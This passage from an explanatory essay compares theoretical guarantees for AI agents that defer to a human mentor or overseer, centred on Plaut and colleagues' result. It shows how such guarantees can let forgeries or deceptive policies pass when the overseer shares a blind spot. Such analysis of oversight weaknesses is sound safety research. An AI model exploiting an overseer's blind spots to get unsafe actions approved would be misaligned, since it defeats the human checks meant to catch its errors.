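A third accountant would allow a majority vote, which always gives an answer but hides any disagreement. If two of the three approve a forgery, it passes by majority vote, whereas a rule requiring unanimity would send the claim for further checks. Unanimity leads to more checks, because a mistake by any one accountant triggers one. If all three share a blind spot, a forgery that falls within it passes under either rule.

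### What guarantees based on a mentor assume

Other guarantees tolerate mistakes by lowering the standard of success. Plaut and colleagues study an agent in an environment where some errors cannot be undone. The agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when the number of possible situations is infinite.

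The agent first chooses a tentative action, using the policies that have predicted the mentor best. It takes that action if the mentor has demonstrated the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the reply. A deceptive policy can influence the tentative action, but the agent won't take that action without such a demonstration.

The proof assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, but the policy doesn't have to be good. Plaut and colleagues define *regret* as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the total the agent earns. If the mentor would also have crashed the car, the agent's crash adds nothing to its regret.

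The theorem therefore still holds when the overseer has a blind spot, as other imitation guarantees do. But compared with an overseer who is always right, the agent's losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of claims.

The agent may even pay a convincing forgery without asking, once the accountant has paid a similar genuine invoice. The proof assumes *local generalization*, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation causes at most a small loss compared with the action the mentor would take in the current one. The accountant would pay the forgery too, so copying the earlier payment causes no loss by this measure.

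Plaut and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 proof by Kosoy, which also allows a mentor who is not always optimal. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward, and so outperform its mentor, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. Her proof also assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

The table sets these two results beside the earlier ones by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda and by Ebtekar and Cohen.

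| Result | What it assumes about the human | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | A correct model of the human is among the hypotheses | Behaviour close to the human's |
| Kosoy (2019) | Never acts unsafely and sometimes acts optimally | Reward close to the best possible |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a fixed policy from a known class | Reward close to the mentor's |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never causes the bad event, if the agent is to avoid it | The agent's own policy does not cause the event first |

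Plaut and colleagues' guarantee also requires many more questions when situations have many relevant features. With n features, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that data collected in advance could reduce this number considerably. If the same accountant had supplied that data, the agent's precedents would contain the accountant's blind spot from the start.
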